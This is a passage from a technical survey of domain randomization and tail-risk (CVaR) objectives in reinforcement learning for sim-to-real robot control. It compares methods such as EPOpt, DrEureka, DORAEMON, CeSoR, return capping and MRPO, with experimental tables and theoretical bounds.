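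Over five random seeds, the optimized distributions raised the hopper's return by 102 percent on average and the walker's by 80 percent. The smallest improvements were 28 and 19 percent, respectively. But the starting point was weak, since a variance of 1 is a very different relative change for gravity than for the mass of a light limb. On a real robot, the search would also require testing every candidate on hardware, so it does not solve the problem of choosing ranges in advance.

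*DrEureka* gets its parameter ranges from simulation and a language model, without robot data. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-4 write a reward function and trained an initial policy with it. They then varied one simulator parameter at a time, with the others at their defaults, and recorded the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeded. Given these bounds, GPT-4 selected the parameters to vary and proposed a range for each. Its explanations drew on everyday physical reasoning. For instance, it kept the bounciness of contacts in the lower half of the permitted range because the task did not involve bouncing.

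They tested 16 such proposals on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to run along a 5-meter track at 2 m/s. The comparisons below use the same reward function, so only the randomization differs.

| Randomization in training | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Ranges designed by people | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| The full bounds | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
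| Random ranges within the bounds | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's ranges within the bounds, average | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4's ranges without the bounds | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |

Ranges designed by people increased the speed by only 0.14 m/s over no randomization, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Random ranges did worse than no randomization. GPT-4's ranges increased the speed by 0.45 m/s on average, so randomization helped here, but only with well-chosen ranges. The best of the 16 policies reached 1.83 m/s, but this overstates the method's performance because the team could identify that policy only by running all 16 on the robot.

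Without the bounds (last row), 15 of GPT-4's 16 proposals produced jerky, dangerous motion, and many triggered the robot's power cutoff. Ma and colleagues also tested the kind of search that Vuong and colleagues used. When they started it with a variance of 1 for every parameter, the resulting policy did not move the real robot forward at all, but when they started it inside the bounds, the robot moved forward at 1.46 m/s.

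Even feasible bounds can be too wide. The upper limit on friction was 10, far above the friction of ordinary floors, and policies trained on the full bounds pushed unusually hard with their hips. The bounds also come from changing one parameter at a time, so a robot may be unable to cope with the heaviest load and the weakest motors at once. A tail objective with a small ε would concentrate training on such combinations, so using these bounds directly is riskier with that objective than with the plain average.

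### Distributions that change during training

Another family of methods lets the distribution change as the policy improves, still without real data. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, start with a deliberately wide distribution P and train on a second distribution Q, which they adjust to increase

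E[J(p) log Q(p)] − c · KL(P‖Q), with p drawn from P.

Here J(p) is the policy's return in model p. The first term moves probability toward models where the return is high. KL(P‖Q) measures how far Q has moved from P, and the constant c sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, Q could concentrate on a few easy models.

Their tests used the simulated hopper and half-cheetah. The initial ranges deliberately included impossible robots, such as some with a negative torso size. Varying one parameter at a time gave these results:

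| Parameter | Initial range | Learned, hopper | Learned, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 10 to 5,000 | 400 to 4,000 | 285 to 2,420 |
| Friction | −3 to 10 | −3 to 3 | 0.65 to 4.39 |
| Joint damping | −10 to 30 | −1 to 26 | −1.65 to 12.9 |

The hopper's learned friction range still includes negative values, which no real floor has. The method favors models in which the policy scores well in the simulator, whether or not they are physically plausible, so someone still has to remove the impossible ones.

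Mozifian and colleagues also combined their method with EPOpt. They drew 100 models for each update, ran one episode in each, and trained on the 10 episodes with the lowest returns. The learned range of the hopper's torso size widened to roughly 0 to 0.14, compared with 0.0015 to 0.09 under ordinary training. The upper end varied by about 0.003 across seven runs of ordinary training, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on the worst episodes may have widened the range by raising the returns of models that the method would otherwise have dropped.

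This is direct evidence that the tail objective and the distribution can affect each other, but weaker evidence that the tail objective produced a better policy. With EPOpt in both cases, policies trained on the learned distribution reached a return of 3,000 in about half as many rounds of training as those trained on a fixed one, but that comparison tests the distribution rather than the objective. The evaluation covered only torso sizes from 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes the part of the range that EPOpt had added. The policies also received the simulator parameters as an input, which a policy on a real robot with unknown friction would not have.

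In 2019, OpenAI took the opposite approach with automatic domain randomization, which starts each parameter near a single value and gradually widens its range. It repeatedly tests the policy with one parameter set at an edge of its current range, and widens the range if the policy does well enough. He and Xu credit the method with helping a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. The original version spent about half its training time on models at the edges, so it already trained more on extreme models. But it selected them by their position in the range, whereas EPOpt selects models by their returns.

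DORAEMON, by Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, makes the growth an explicit optimization problem. It looks for a policy and a distribution P that

maximize H(P) = −E[log P(p)], subject to Pr(success) ≥ α.

H is the entropy, a measure of spread. For a uniform distribution, it equals the logarithm of the width, so doubling the width adds log 2. The designer supplies the outer limits, a definition of success and the required success rate α.

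DORAEMON alternates between improving the policy and widening the distribution. After a batch of episodes, it reweights the observed successes to estimate the success rate under nearby distributions without running extra episodes. It then picks the widest nearby distribution whose estimated success rate is at least α. If the current rate has already fallen below α, it first moves to the nearby distribution with the most successes, which may be narrower.

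The team tested the result on a real robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target without knowing the box's center of mass. Training varied 17 parameters: the box's mass and center of mass, the friction of the surface, and 14 values for damping and friction in the arm's joints. They ran each method 30 times on the arm.

| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Successes on the arm |
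|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 15% | 4 of 30 |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| OpenAI's range growth | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Mozifian and colleagues' method | 38% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 |

Unlike the Laikago, this arm clearly benefited from randomization, provided the distribution grew gradually. Tiboni and colleagues report that varying more than the center of mass was crucial for smooth motion on the real arm. Starting with the full range was worse than no randomization, because none of the ten policies trained that way learned any useful behavior. DORAEMON had only four more successes in 30 than the next best method, too small a difference to settle which is better. All five methods train on the plain average, so the differences come from the distribution.

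Combining DORAEMON with a tail objective would need care. Its experiments use α = 0.5, so up to half of the episodes can fail. If failure means a return below a threshold, as in most of the simulated tests, the worst tenth of the episodes would normally all be failures. Some of those failures may come from models in which success is impossible.

In their toy problem, a cart must balance on a slope of up to 90 degrees in either direction. If its motor can produce at most half the force of gravity, it can hold its position only on slopes up to 30 degrees, a third of the full range. If slopes are drawn uniformly, even a policy that handles every feasible slope fails two thirds of the time. The worst 10% of cases (ε = 0.1) would then consist entirely of slopes that no policy can handle, so the objective would not measure performance on the feasible ones. Using ε = 0.1 requires a distribution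 in which failures are much rarer than one in ten.

### Parameters that vary together

Most of these methods draw each parameter independently. DORAEMON gives each one its own Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and can be sharply peaked or completely flat. Vuong and colleagues used separate normal distributions and left correlations between parameters to future work.

Sampling parameters independently is convenient but can produce implausible robots. For the Laikago, the randomized mass ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times its default and the inertia from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Independent sampling could therefore pair the lowest mass with the highest inertia. Since inertia is mass times the square of its typical distance from the axis, the mass would have to sit about 37 percent farther out, which is hard to achieve in a body of fixed size. Sampling the mass first and then modestly varying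 its placement would avoid such cases.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. If 17 parameters vary independently, about 83 percent of the sampled models have at least one parameter in the outermost tenth of its distribution, because 1 − 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.83. Most of these models may not hurt the policy's performance, but a tail objective selects the ones that do, whether or not they are realistic.

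Correlations between parameters can also reflect what a designer knows. The soft-robot study estimated the physical properties of a simulated trunk from one recording of its motion during a reaching task. The estimates were 52 percent too high for mass and 53 percent too high for stiffness, so their ratio was almost exactly right. In the pushing task, the errors were 24 and 23 percent. A trunk that is both heavier and stiffer evidently moves much like a lighter, softer one. A distribution in which mass and stiffness rise together would represent this knowledge better than two independent ranges, because independent ranges also include heavy, soft trunks that the recording makes unlikely.

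How much these choices matter depends on the task. The same study trained ten policies on randomly chosen uniform ranges. Some did well at reaching, but on average the ten failed at pushing a cube, where contact makes the motion more sensitive to the physics.

### What theory says about the plain average

Chen and Hu give conditions under which training for the best average return is enough. They treat the simulator as a set of models and assume that one of them matches the real world exactly. They bound the *gap*, the difference in real-world return between the best possible policy and the policy with the best average return over the set.

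For the main step in the proof, suppose there are M equally likely models, and some policy comes within C of the best return in each. Its average gap is at most C. The policy with the best average return has an average gap no larger than that, so its M gaps add up to at most MC. No gap can be negative, so each one, including its gap in the real world, is at most MC.

It remains to show that a policy with a small C exists. Such a policy remembers early observations and uses them to infer which model it is in. If the models are easy to tell apart, the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of the episode length H. In general it grows roughly as √H, so the average loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Chen and Hu also prove that no policy can guarantee slower growth than √H in every such problem.

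With infinitely many models, 1/ν replaces M, where ν is the probability of drawing a model close to the real one. The bound also gains a term for how much the return varies among those nearby models. Widening the distribution therefore weakens the guarantee. If 17 parameters vary uniformly and independently, doubling every range divides ν by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be far smaller, but adding every available parameter "to be safe" can still weaken the guarantee.

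The same argument would give a tighter bound if training minimized the mean of the largest fraction ε of the gaps. The policy that comes within C everywhere has a tail mean of at most C, so the trained policy does too. Its gap on a model with probability ν no greater than ε is then at most Cε/ν, instead of C/ν. At ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 5C instead of 50C.

EPOpt lacks this guarantee because it ranks episodes by their returns, so models in which every policy scores badly can fill the tail it trains on. Ranking episodes by the gap between their return and the best possible return in the same model would avoid this, but would require estimating that best return for each model.

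Two of Chen and Hu's assumptions are hard for robots to meet. The first is that the real world is in the set of simulators, which is false if the simulators leave out a physical effect. The second is that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. A robot that falls over and cannot get up violates this, and without the assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate.

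Two papers from 2025 get sharper results for linear-quadratic control, a standard test case in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates an unknown system from N experiments and compares three ways of designing a controller. The first treats the estimate as exact. The second, robust control, minimizes the worst loss over a confidence region around the estimate. The third, domain randomization, minimizes the average cost over the same region.

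The region is an ellipsoid, so it can account for correlations between parameters and extend further in directions that the data constrain poorly. Its width shrinks as 1/√N. With this choice, the extra control cost from randomization shrinks as 1/N, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Robust control also achieves 1/N, but with a larger bound, and the team conjectures that its caution really does make it perform worse.

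Caution helps when data are scarce. In one example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control, but the estimated factor is 1.01. The controller designed for the estimate reduces the true factor only to 1.0076, so the state still grows without limit. Robust control over any range from 0.3 to 1.8 that includes the true value stabilizes the system.

In simulations of a system with three state variables, randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than treating the estimate as exact, and randomization later outperformed robust control. The team could not prove randomization's early advantage because, with a wide distribution, they could not rule out a controller that does very badly near the true system and well elsewhere, a trade-off that a tail objective is meant to discourage.

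These results may make the plain average look safer than it is for robots. In linear-quadratic control, a controller that fails to stabilize a small share of the models has an infinite average cost, so minimizing the average rules it out. A walking robot that falls usually only stops collecting reward, and high returns under other simulator parameters can make up for the lost reward.

*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent finds the controller with the best average performance over a finite sample of systems, if the systems are similar enough. Even in the most favorable case, the proof requires that the matrices describing any two systems differ by no more than about two millionths. In practice, the method worked far beyond this limit. It converged for a pendulum whose mass and length each varied by 25 percent,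 and the team found no failures caused by differences between systems unless no single controller could stabilize them all.

Their method also needs a controller that stabilizes every sampled system, which may be hard to find. They find one by starting with a small discount factor, which gives future costs little weight, and raising it in stages. Like DORAEMON's growing ranges, this starts with an easier problem, but leaves the distribution unchanged.

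They also replaced the average with a smooth measure of risk, (1/t) log E[exp(tJ)], where J is now a cost. This measure approaches the average as t goes to 0 and the worst case as t grows. Gradient descent converged in their pendulum experiment at t = 1, although they have no proof that it always will.

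## Training on the worst part of each batch

Once a designer has chosen the parameter distribution and the tail level ε, EPOpt needs only a small change to ordinary domain randomization. For each update of the policy, Rajeswaran and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw N parameter vectors p₁, …, p_N from the parameter distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each model M(pₖ) and record the discounted return Rₖ.
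3. Find the ε-quantile of the N returns.
4. Keep the episodes whose returns are at or below the quantile and discard the rest.
5. Take one step of a standard policy-gradient method, using only the kept episodes.

At ε = 1, step 4 discards nothing.

With N = 240 episodes of up to 1,000 time steps each, a batch holds up to 240,000 steps. At ε = 0.1, only the worst 24 episodes are kept. For the hopper, these may contain well under a tenth of the batch's steps, because an episode ends early when the robot falls.

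The ranking uses discounted returns, but the team evaluated the finished policies on undiscounted returns. The difference can matter in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, rewards after step 500 contribute less than 1 percent of the discounted return, so a robot that falls at that point could easily stay out of the tail.

For step 5 they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which improves the policy while limiting how much the probabilities of its commands can change in one update. REINFORCE, an older method without such a limit, did much worse, though they compared the two only at ε = 1.

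### The gradient of the tail

A policy-gradient method estimates how small changes to the policy's weights would change the objective. For the CVaR of episode returns, Tamar and colleagues derived the formula

∇CVaR_ε = E[(R − q) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), given R ≤ q].

Here R is an episode's return, q is the ε-quantile of the returns, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives command aₜ in state sₜ. Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes that command more likely, and moving them in the direction of the sum over t makes the whole episode's commands more likely.

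The factor R − q sets the sign and size of each episode's weight in the update. It is never positive in the tail, so the update makes the commands of the worst episodes less likely, and the episodes with the lowest R get the largest negative weights. To estimate the gradient from a batch, one replaces q with the sample quantile and averages over the εN kept episodes.

The drawn mass or friction affects how likely an episode is, but the probability of drawing a given value doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Its derivative is therefore zero, and the simulator's physics doesn't appear in the gradient formula. A heavy robot and an unlucky starting position count the same way in the gradient, so it optimizes the tail of episodes pooled across models, not the tail within each model.

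The gradient follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, η − E[(η − R)⁺]/ε, which is largest at η = q. A small change in η has no first-order effect there, so one can hold η at q and differentiate only the episode probabilities. The gradient of an expected value E[g(R)] is E[g(R) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]. Setting g(R) = −(q − R)⁺/ε gives the formula above, because (q − R)⁺ is zero outside the tail.

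Ordinary policy-gradient training can subtract any constant from the return without changing the gradient on average. This constant, called the *baseline*, is used to reduce noise. When training uses only the tail, the baseline has to be the quantile. For example, suppose a policy gives a bad command, with a return of 10, in 40 percent of episodes and a good command, with a return of 20, in the rest. At ε = 0.5 the tail contains all the bad episodes and a few good ones, so the quantile is 20. Subtracting it gives the bad episodes a weight of −10 and the good ones 0, so the update makes the bad command rarer. Without the subtraction, the weights are 10 and 20, and the update makes the bad command more common because bad episodes outnumber good ones in the tail by four to one.

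EPOpt also uses a baseline other than the quantile, a linear function that predicts the remaining return at each time step. Rajeswaran and colleagues fit it only to the kept episodes. In the example it would predict the tail's mean, 12, so the weights become −2 and 8, and the update has the right direction but only a third of the correct strength. EPOpt therefore follows the tail gradient only approximately. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that shortcuts of this kind reduce noise but add some bias, so the convergence proof for the exact formula may not apply.

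### How training fails

The most obvious drawback is that most of the data is discarded. A run of 200 updates simulates 48,000 episodes, and at ε = 0.1 throughout, only 4,800 of them would influence the policy. The learning curve therefore rises slowly per simulated step. The problem worsens quickly as ε shrinks. When Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player at ε = 0.01 with 200 games per update, each update used only two games. They more than doubled the speed of convergence with *importance sampling*, which draws bad games more often and gives each one less weight to compensate.

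The cutoff is also noisy. With 240 episodes, the share of the true distribution that lies below the sample 10th percentile has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The cutoff therefore usually falls between the true 6th and 14th percentiles, and a different set of models enters the tail in each batch, which makes the learning curve jagged. Tamar and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the batch size. Their convergence proof requires batches that keep growing during training, whereas EPOpt holds N fixed.

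A more serious problem was that learning became unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used a small ε from the first update. They suggest that penalizing poor episodes so heavily restricts the exploration needed to find good ones. They instead trained for 100 updates at ε = 1 and then for 100 at the target level. A policy labeled ε = 0.1 therefore spent half its training on the plain average, so comparing it with a policy trained at ε = 1 for all 200 updates measures the effect of the tail objective in the second half only.

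They tested the baseline separately. At ε = 1, training without a baseline was slow and reached poor returns. They then trained for 100 updates at ε = 1 with a baseline and switched to ε = 0.1, either keeping the baseline or removing it. When they removed it, the average return fell very quickly. The example of the two commands suggests why. A hopper earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, so even bad episodes usually have positive returns, and without a baseline the update reinforces whatever the policy did in them.

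Greenberg and colleagues describe another failure, which they call *blindness to success*. In their test, a simulated agent in a maze must reach a target worth 16 points and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The short route has the higher average return, but a longer route that avoids the guard has the better CVaR at ε = 0.05.

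They trained an agent with the gradient of Tamar and colleagues. At times the agent took the long route in as many as half of a batch's episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so no update used them. In most batches, the agent wandered through all of the worst episodes without meeting the guard or finding the target. Each of these episodes returned exactly −32, so every weight R − q was zero and the learning curve went flat.

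This is hard to escape by luck. If a fraction β of the episodes share the lowest return, and β is greater than ε, then Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability of escaping within n updates by

n · exp(−2N(β − ε)²).

With N = 240, ε = 0.1, β = 0.3 and 100 updates, this is less than one in two million. Exact ties are unlikely for a hopper because its reward varies continuously with its speed, so the gradient would rarely vanish completely. But the kept episodes may still not include a good gait.

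EPOpt's warm start at ε = 1 helps with this because every episode counts at first. But it can also lead training to the wrong solution, as in the maze, where a warm start on the average return taught the agent only the short route. A warm start is safest when the best behavior on average is close to the best in the tail. This seems true of the hopper but may not be true of a robot that must choose between a fast gait and a stable one.

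### Drawing hard models more often

Greenberg and colleagues choose training conditions separately from episodes to avoid blindness while keeping the caution. Their algorithm, CeSoR, lowers the tail level linearly from 1 to ε over the first 80 percent of training and then holds it there. For a target of 0.05, the tail level is still about 0.41 halfway through training, when EPOpt jumps straight to its target.

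A high tail level early on would normally make training less cautious. CeSoR compensates by drawing difficult conditions more often, which in a robot simulator could mean heavy bodies or slippery floors. After each batch, it fits a second distribution, Q, to the conditions of the worst episodes. It draws 80 percent of the next batch from Q and the rest from the original distribution, P. Each episode drawn from Q with conditions p gets a weight of P(p)/Q(p), so if heavy robots are three times as common under Q as under P, each of those episodes with a heavy robot counts a third as much.

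The method uses the other 20 percent of the batch to detect changes in the policy's weak spots and to set the cutoff. With 400 episodes per batch, that is 80 episodes for estimating the quantile. At ε = 0.05, the cutoff depends on the four worst of those 80, so the quantile estimate is still noisy.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most ε times its usual value, which makes up for the discarded data. A sampler that controls only some of the conditions provides part of this benefit.

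In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training combined the sampler and the schedule. Training with the sampler alone still ignored the long route, and with the schedule alone the agent encountered that route but settled on the short one.

In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver who rarely braked hard, and the training target was the CVaR at ε = 0.01. CeSoR lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28 percent relative to the other methods. Standard tail training is meant to optimize CVaR, but even by that measure it did worse than ordinary training, which optimizes the average return.

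This kind of sampling is easy in a robot simulator because the designer controls every parameter, but many parameters make weighting difficult because small differences in probability multiply. Suppose each of a model's 17 independent parameter values is 1.2 times as likely under Q as under P. The model is then 1.2¹⁷, or about 22, times as likely under Q, so its correct weight is about 1/22. Greenberg and colleagues restrict the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability, so this model would receive more than four times its correct weight.

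### Keeping every episode

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but limits each return R to a cap C, then maximizes the average capped return, E[min(R, C)]. In the earlier example, with a cap of 40, the policy whose returns run from 10 to 100 scores 34 and the steady policy scores 40, because returns above the cap no longer make up for the low ones.

Maximizing the capped average gives the same policy as maximizing the threshold formula with η fixed at C, because min(R, C) equals C − (C − R)⁺. Mead and colleagues prove that if C equals the ε-quantile of R under the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximizes the capped average also maximizes the CVaR.

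That quantile isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training. After each update, the cap moves part of the way toward the current policy's ε-quantile but never drops below a minimum that the designer sets.

The minimum cap matters because if the cap equals the current quantile, the capped objective has the same average gradient as the tail formula, apart from a factor of ε, and therefore the same blind spot. Suppose the bad command from the earlier example occurs in 60 percent of episodes. At ε = 0.5 the quantile is 10, so every capped return is 10 and the good command scores no higher than the bad one. A minimum cap of 15 would restore the difference. Capping also reduces noise because it lets training fit a value function, which predicts the remaining return, to the whole batch.

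Mead and colleagues apply the cap to rewards as they arrive. Once an episode's running total reaches C, further reward adds nothing. A hopper that reaches the cap at step 700 therefore earns no reward for staying upright for the last 300 steps. The policy also receives the running total as an input, because the best command for CVaR can depend on the reward collected so far. A physical robot would have to compute its own reward to use such a policy.

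They compared capping with two methods that discard episodes: the gradient of Tamar and colleagues, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO, applied to the worst episodes only. They ran each method with six random seeds in a harder version of the guarded maze at ε = 0.05.

| Training method | Learned the long route | Learned the short route | Never reached the target reliably |
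|---|---|---|---|
| Tail gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping with PPO | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a simpler maze, PPO trained on the worst episodes also found the long route every time, but capping needed about half as many simulated steps.

Choosing the minimum cap can be difficult. In both mazes, a low minimum worked, but a high one, set at the best policy's quantile, led training to the short route. In a simulated moon landing, a low minimum did not work consistently, and the team first had to train a policy on the average return for 400,000 steps to find a suitable value. Neither Mead and colleagues nor Greenberg and colleagues tested their methods on a robot with randomized physics, so the size of the gain in that setting is unknown.

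Weighting models by rank is a milder alternative to a cutoff. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives a model the weight (k + 1)(1 − x)ᵏ, where x is the share of models on which the policy does no better. At k = 0 this is the plain average. At k = 9 the worst tenth of the models gets 65 percent of the total weight. No model drops out completely, and models near the cutoff no longer move in and out of the tail. The paper reports average and worst-case returns comparable to those of the best earlier methods.

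One version of their algorithm divides the parameter space into small blocks and ranks them by the policy's mean return in each. This comes closer to the per-model tail than EPOpt does, but it is practical only when there are few parameters, because each added parameter multiplies the number of blocks.

### Adding good models near the worst one

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, start from a different guarantee. They prove that a policy's return in the worst model is at least its average return minus two penalties. One penalty grows with the difference in physics between the worst model and the others, and the second grows with the size of the policy update. Raising the average return over models that resemble the worst one should therefore also improve the return in the worst one.

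Their algorithm, MRPO, finds the model p_w with the lowest return in the batch and keeps every model p for which

R(p) − κ‖p − p_w‖ ≥ R(p_w).

Here ‖p − p_w‖ is the distance between the two parameter vectors, and κ is the weight on that distance. For example, if the worst model has a return of 500 and κ = 60, a model at distance 5 needs a return of at least 800 to stay in the batch. At κ = 0 every model qualifies, and MRPO becomes plain domain randomization. As κ grows, fewer models qualify, until only the worst one remains.

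EPOpt would discard the model with a return of 800 because the policy does well in it. MRPO keeps that model because a gait that works on a slightly lighter robot may help the policy learn to control the heaviest one. This directly addresses blindness to success, as long as similar parameters require similar behavior.

The theory supports the general idea more than the exact rule. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the proof multiplies the difference in physics by 19,800, while no discounted return can exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless the models are almost identical. Jiang and colleagues note that the theoretical coefficient would leave very few episodes, so they replace it with the tunable κ. The distance also depends on units, so a density in the hundreds would far outweigh a friction coefficient near 1 unless the designer rescaled the parameters first.

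Their proof that the worst-case return never falls also assumes that this return changes little between consecutive updates. In practice, they estimated the worst-case return from one episode in each of 100 models, and compared the other models with the worst tenth instead of a single worst model.

They trained policies for six simulated tasks with plain randomization, MRPO, and their own version of EPOpt, which trained only on the worst tenth of the episodes. All three used PPO, the same parameter ranges and four random seeds. Each cell gives the average return over all models, followed by the average over the worst tenth.

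| Task | Plain randomization | EPOpt version | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,305 / 1,700 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopper | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 | 929 / 351 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 | 9,185 / 5,137 |
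| Cart-pole | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 | 999 / 988 |

The EPOpt version did worse than plain randomization *on the worst tenth* in three of the six tasks. It did better in the other three, but its lead was much larger than the variation between runs only on the double pendulum. Both methods drew models from the same ranges, so this comparison tests the tail objective fairly directly, and its benefit here was unreliable.

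The test put EPOpt at a disadvantage in two ways. All methods ran for the same number of updates, so the EPOpt version learned from a tenth as many episodes. It also seems to have lacked the warm start that Rajeswaran and colleagues had found necessary, since it trained only on the worst tenth. The result may therefore reflect the difficulty of optimizing the tail more than whether the tail is the right objective. Other robust methods have had similar trouble. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) cites reports that methods which train against an adversary sometimes have lower worst-case returns than the non-robust methods they build on.

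MRPO scored higher than plain randomization on the worst tenth in all six tasks, but its average was lower for the walker and the half-cheetah. Of four fixed values of κ tested on the hopper, 5 gave the highest average and 60 gave the highest score on the worst tenth. Jiang and colleagues therefore raise κ gradually during training, which resembles the schedules for ε.

### Thousands of simulators at once

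Simulated data is much faster to generate now than when Rajeswaran and colleagues ran their 240 episodes on six processors. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained walking policies with 2,048 simulated robots in parallel. A run of 30,000 steps per robot, about 61 million in total, took roughly 15 minutes on one graphics card. EPOpt's 200 updates used at most 48 million steps.

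At this scale, discarding episodes is practical and the quantile estimate is less noisy. With 2,048 episodes at ε = 0.1, 205 remain, and the cutoff usually falls between the true 9th and 11th percentiles. The harder problem is that EPOpt ranks complete episodes, while parallel training usually updates the policy after a short stretch of each one. If every robot runs for 25 steps between updates, a 1,000-step episode spans 40 updates, and its return reflects 40 different policies. Waiting for all the episodes to finish before updating would avoid this but lose much of the speed of parallel training.

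Zeng and Dixit instead estimate an episode's return from its first T steps. They add γᵀV(s_T) to the sum of the discounted rewards from those steps, where the value function V predicts the discounted return from state s_T onward. Their method maximizes the average return subject to a constraint on the CVaR. An earlier version, which used neither estimated returns nor limits on the size of the penalty, was unstable and converged more slowly. The comparison changed both features at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

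They also tested return capping and a method that learns the whole distribution of returns, both at ε = 0.25 with ten runs each. Both tended to learn less from successful episodes than plain PPO. But the learning curves show the mean return in the training environment, which neither method tries to maximize, so a somewhat lower curve doesn't prove that either method failed at the tail.

Of the methods in this section, capping needs the least change to a parallel setup. Each robot keeps a running total, and all share one cap, which training can update from whichever episodes have finished. CeSoR's sampler can pick new parameters whenever a robot restarts, but it has to store a weight for each episode. MRPO and EPOpt need comparable returns for the whole batch before they can select anything.

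When the simulator parameters vary, a heavy robot and a light one can reach nearly the same state at step T. A value function that takes only the state as input would predict nearly the same future return for both, so the estimated return misses part of the difference between models that the tail is supposed to capture.

The remedy is to give the simulator parameters to the value function but not to the policy. This is possible because the value function is needed only during training, when every simulator parameter is available. One example is the critic described earlier, which Xie, Sodhani and colleagues use to rank models. A prediction takes one pass through a network instead of an episode, so training can rank thousands of parameter vectors between updates.

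The predictions are least reliable for rare parameter values, and when ε is small, many of the selected models have such values. If the network wrongly predicts a low return for an extreme combination, training may focus on a model that the policy already handles. Running episodes in a sample of the selected models would reveal such errors, but it would require some of the simulation that the predictions were meant to avoid.

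## Setting the tail level and testing in simulation

A designer can choose the tail level ε by training a policy at each of several values and comparing the results in simulation. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies at eight values of ε, and a ninth policy on a single model with the average parameter values. They tested each policy on a grid of simulator parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
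|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.75 | 3,133 | 1,005 | 1,516 | 2,187 | 3,363 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.4 | 3,126 | 1,013 | 1,241 | 3,114 | 3,412 |
| ε = 0.3 | 3,121 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
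| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

### What the hopper gained from each step

Randomization alone (ε = 1) raised the mean by 1,514 and the 10th percentile by 940 over the single-model policy. Lowering ε to 0.1 raised the 10th percentile by another 1,494 but lowered the mean by 161. Randomization therefore accounted for the whole gain in the mean and about two fifths of the gain at the 10th percentile.

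How much of the gain comes from randomization and how much from the tail objective depends on the percentile. At the 5th percentile, randomization added 846 to the return and the tail objective added only 420, because hopper returns fall into two groups. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. The single-model policy fell short of 2,500 in more than half of the tests, the ε = 1 policy in a quarter to a half, and the ε = 0.1 policy in 5 to 10 percent. The tail objective made failures much rarer, but the remaining failures still had low returns.

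The paper does not report the CVaR, but the percentiles it gives bound it. If no return is negative, the worst tenth of returns averages between 809 and 2,233 for the ε = 0.1 policy and between 599 and 1,276 for the ε = 1 policy. The ε = 0.1 policy probably has the higher CVaR, but the two ranges overlap.

Lowering ε to 0.05 raised the 5th percentile by 44 but lowered every other result in the table, including the 10th percentile. Noisier training may be the cause, since each update at that level uses only 12 of the 240 episodes.

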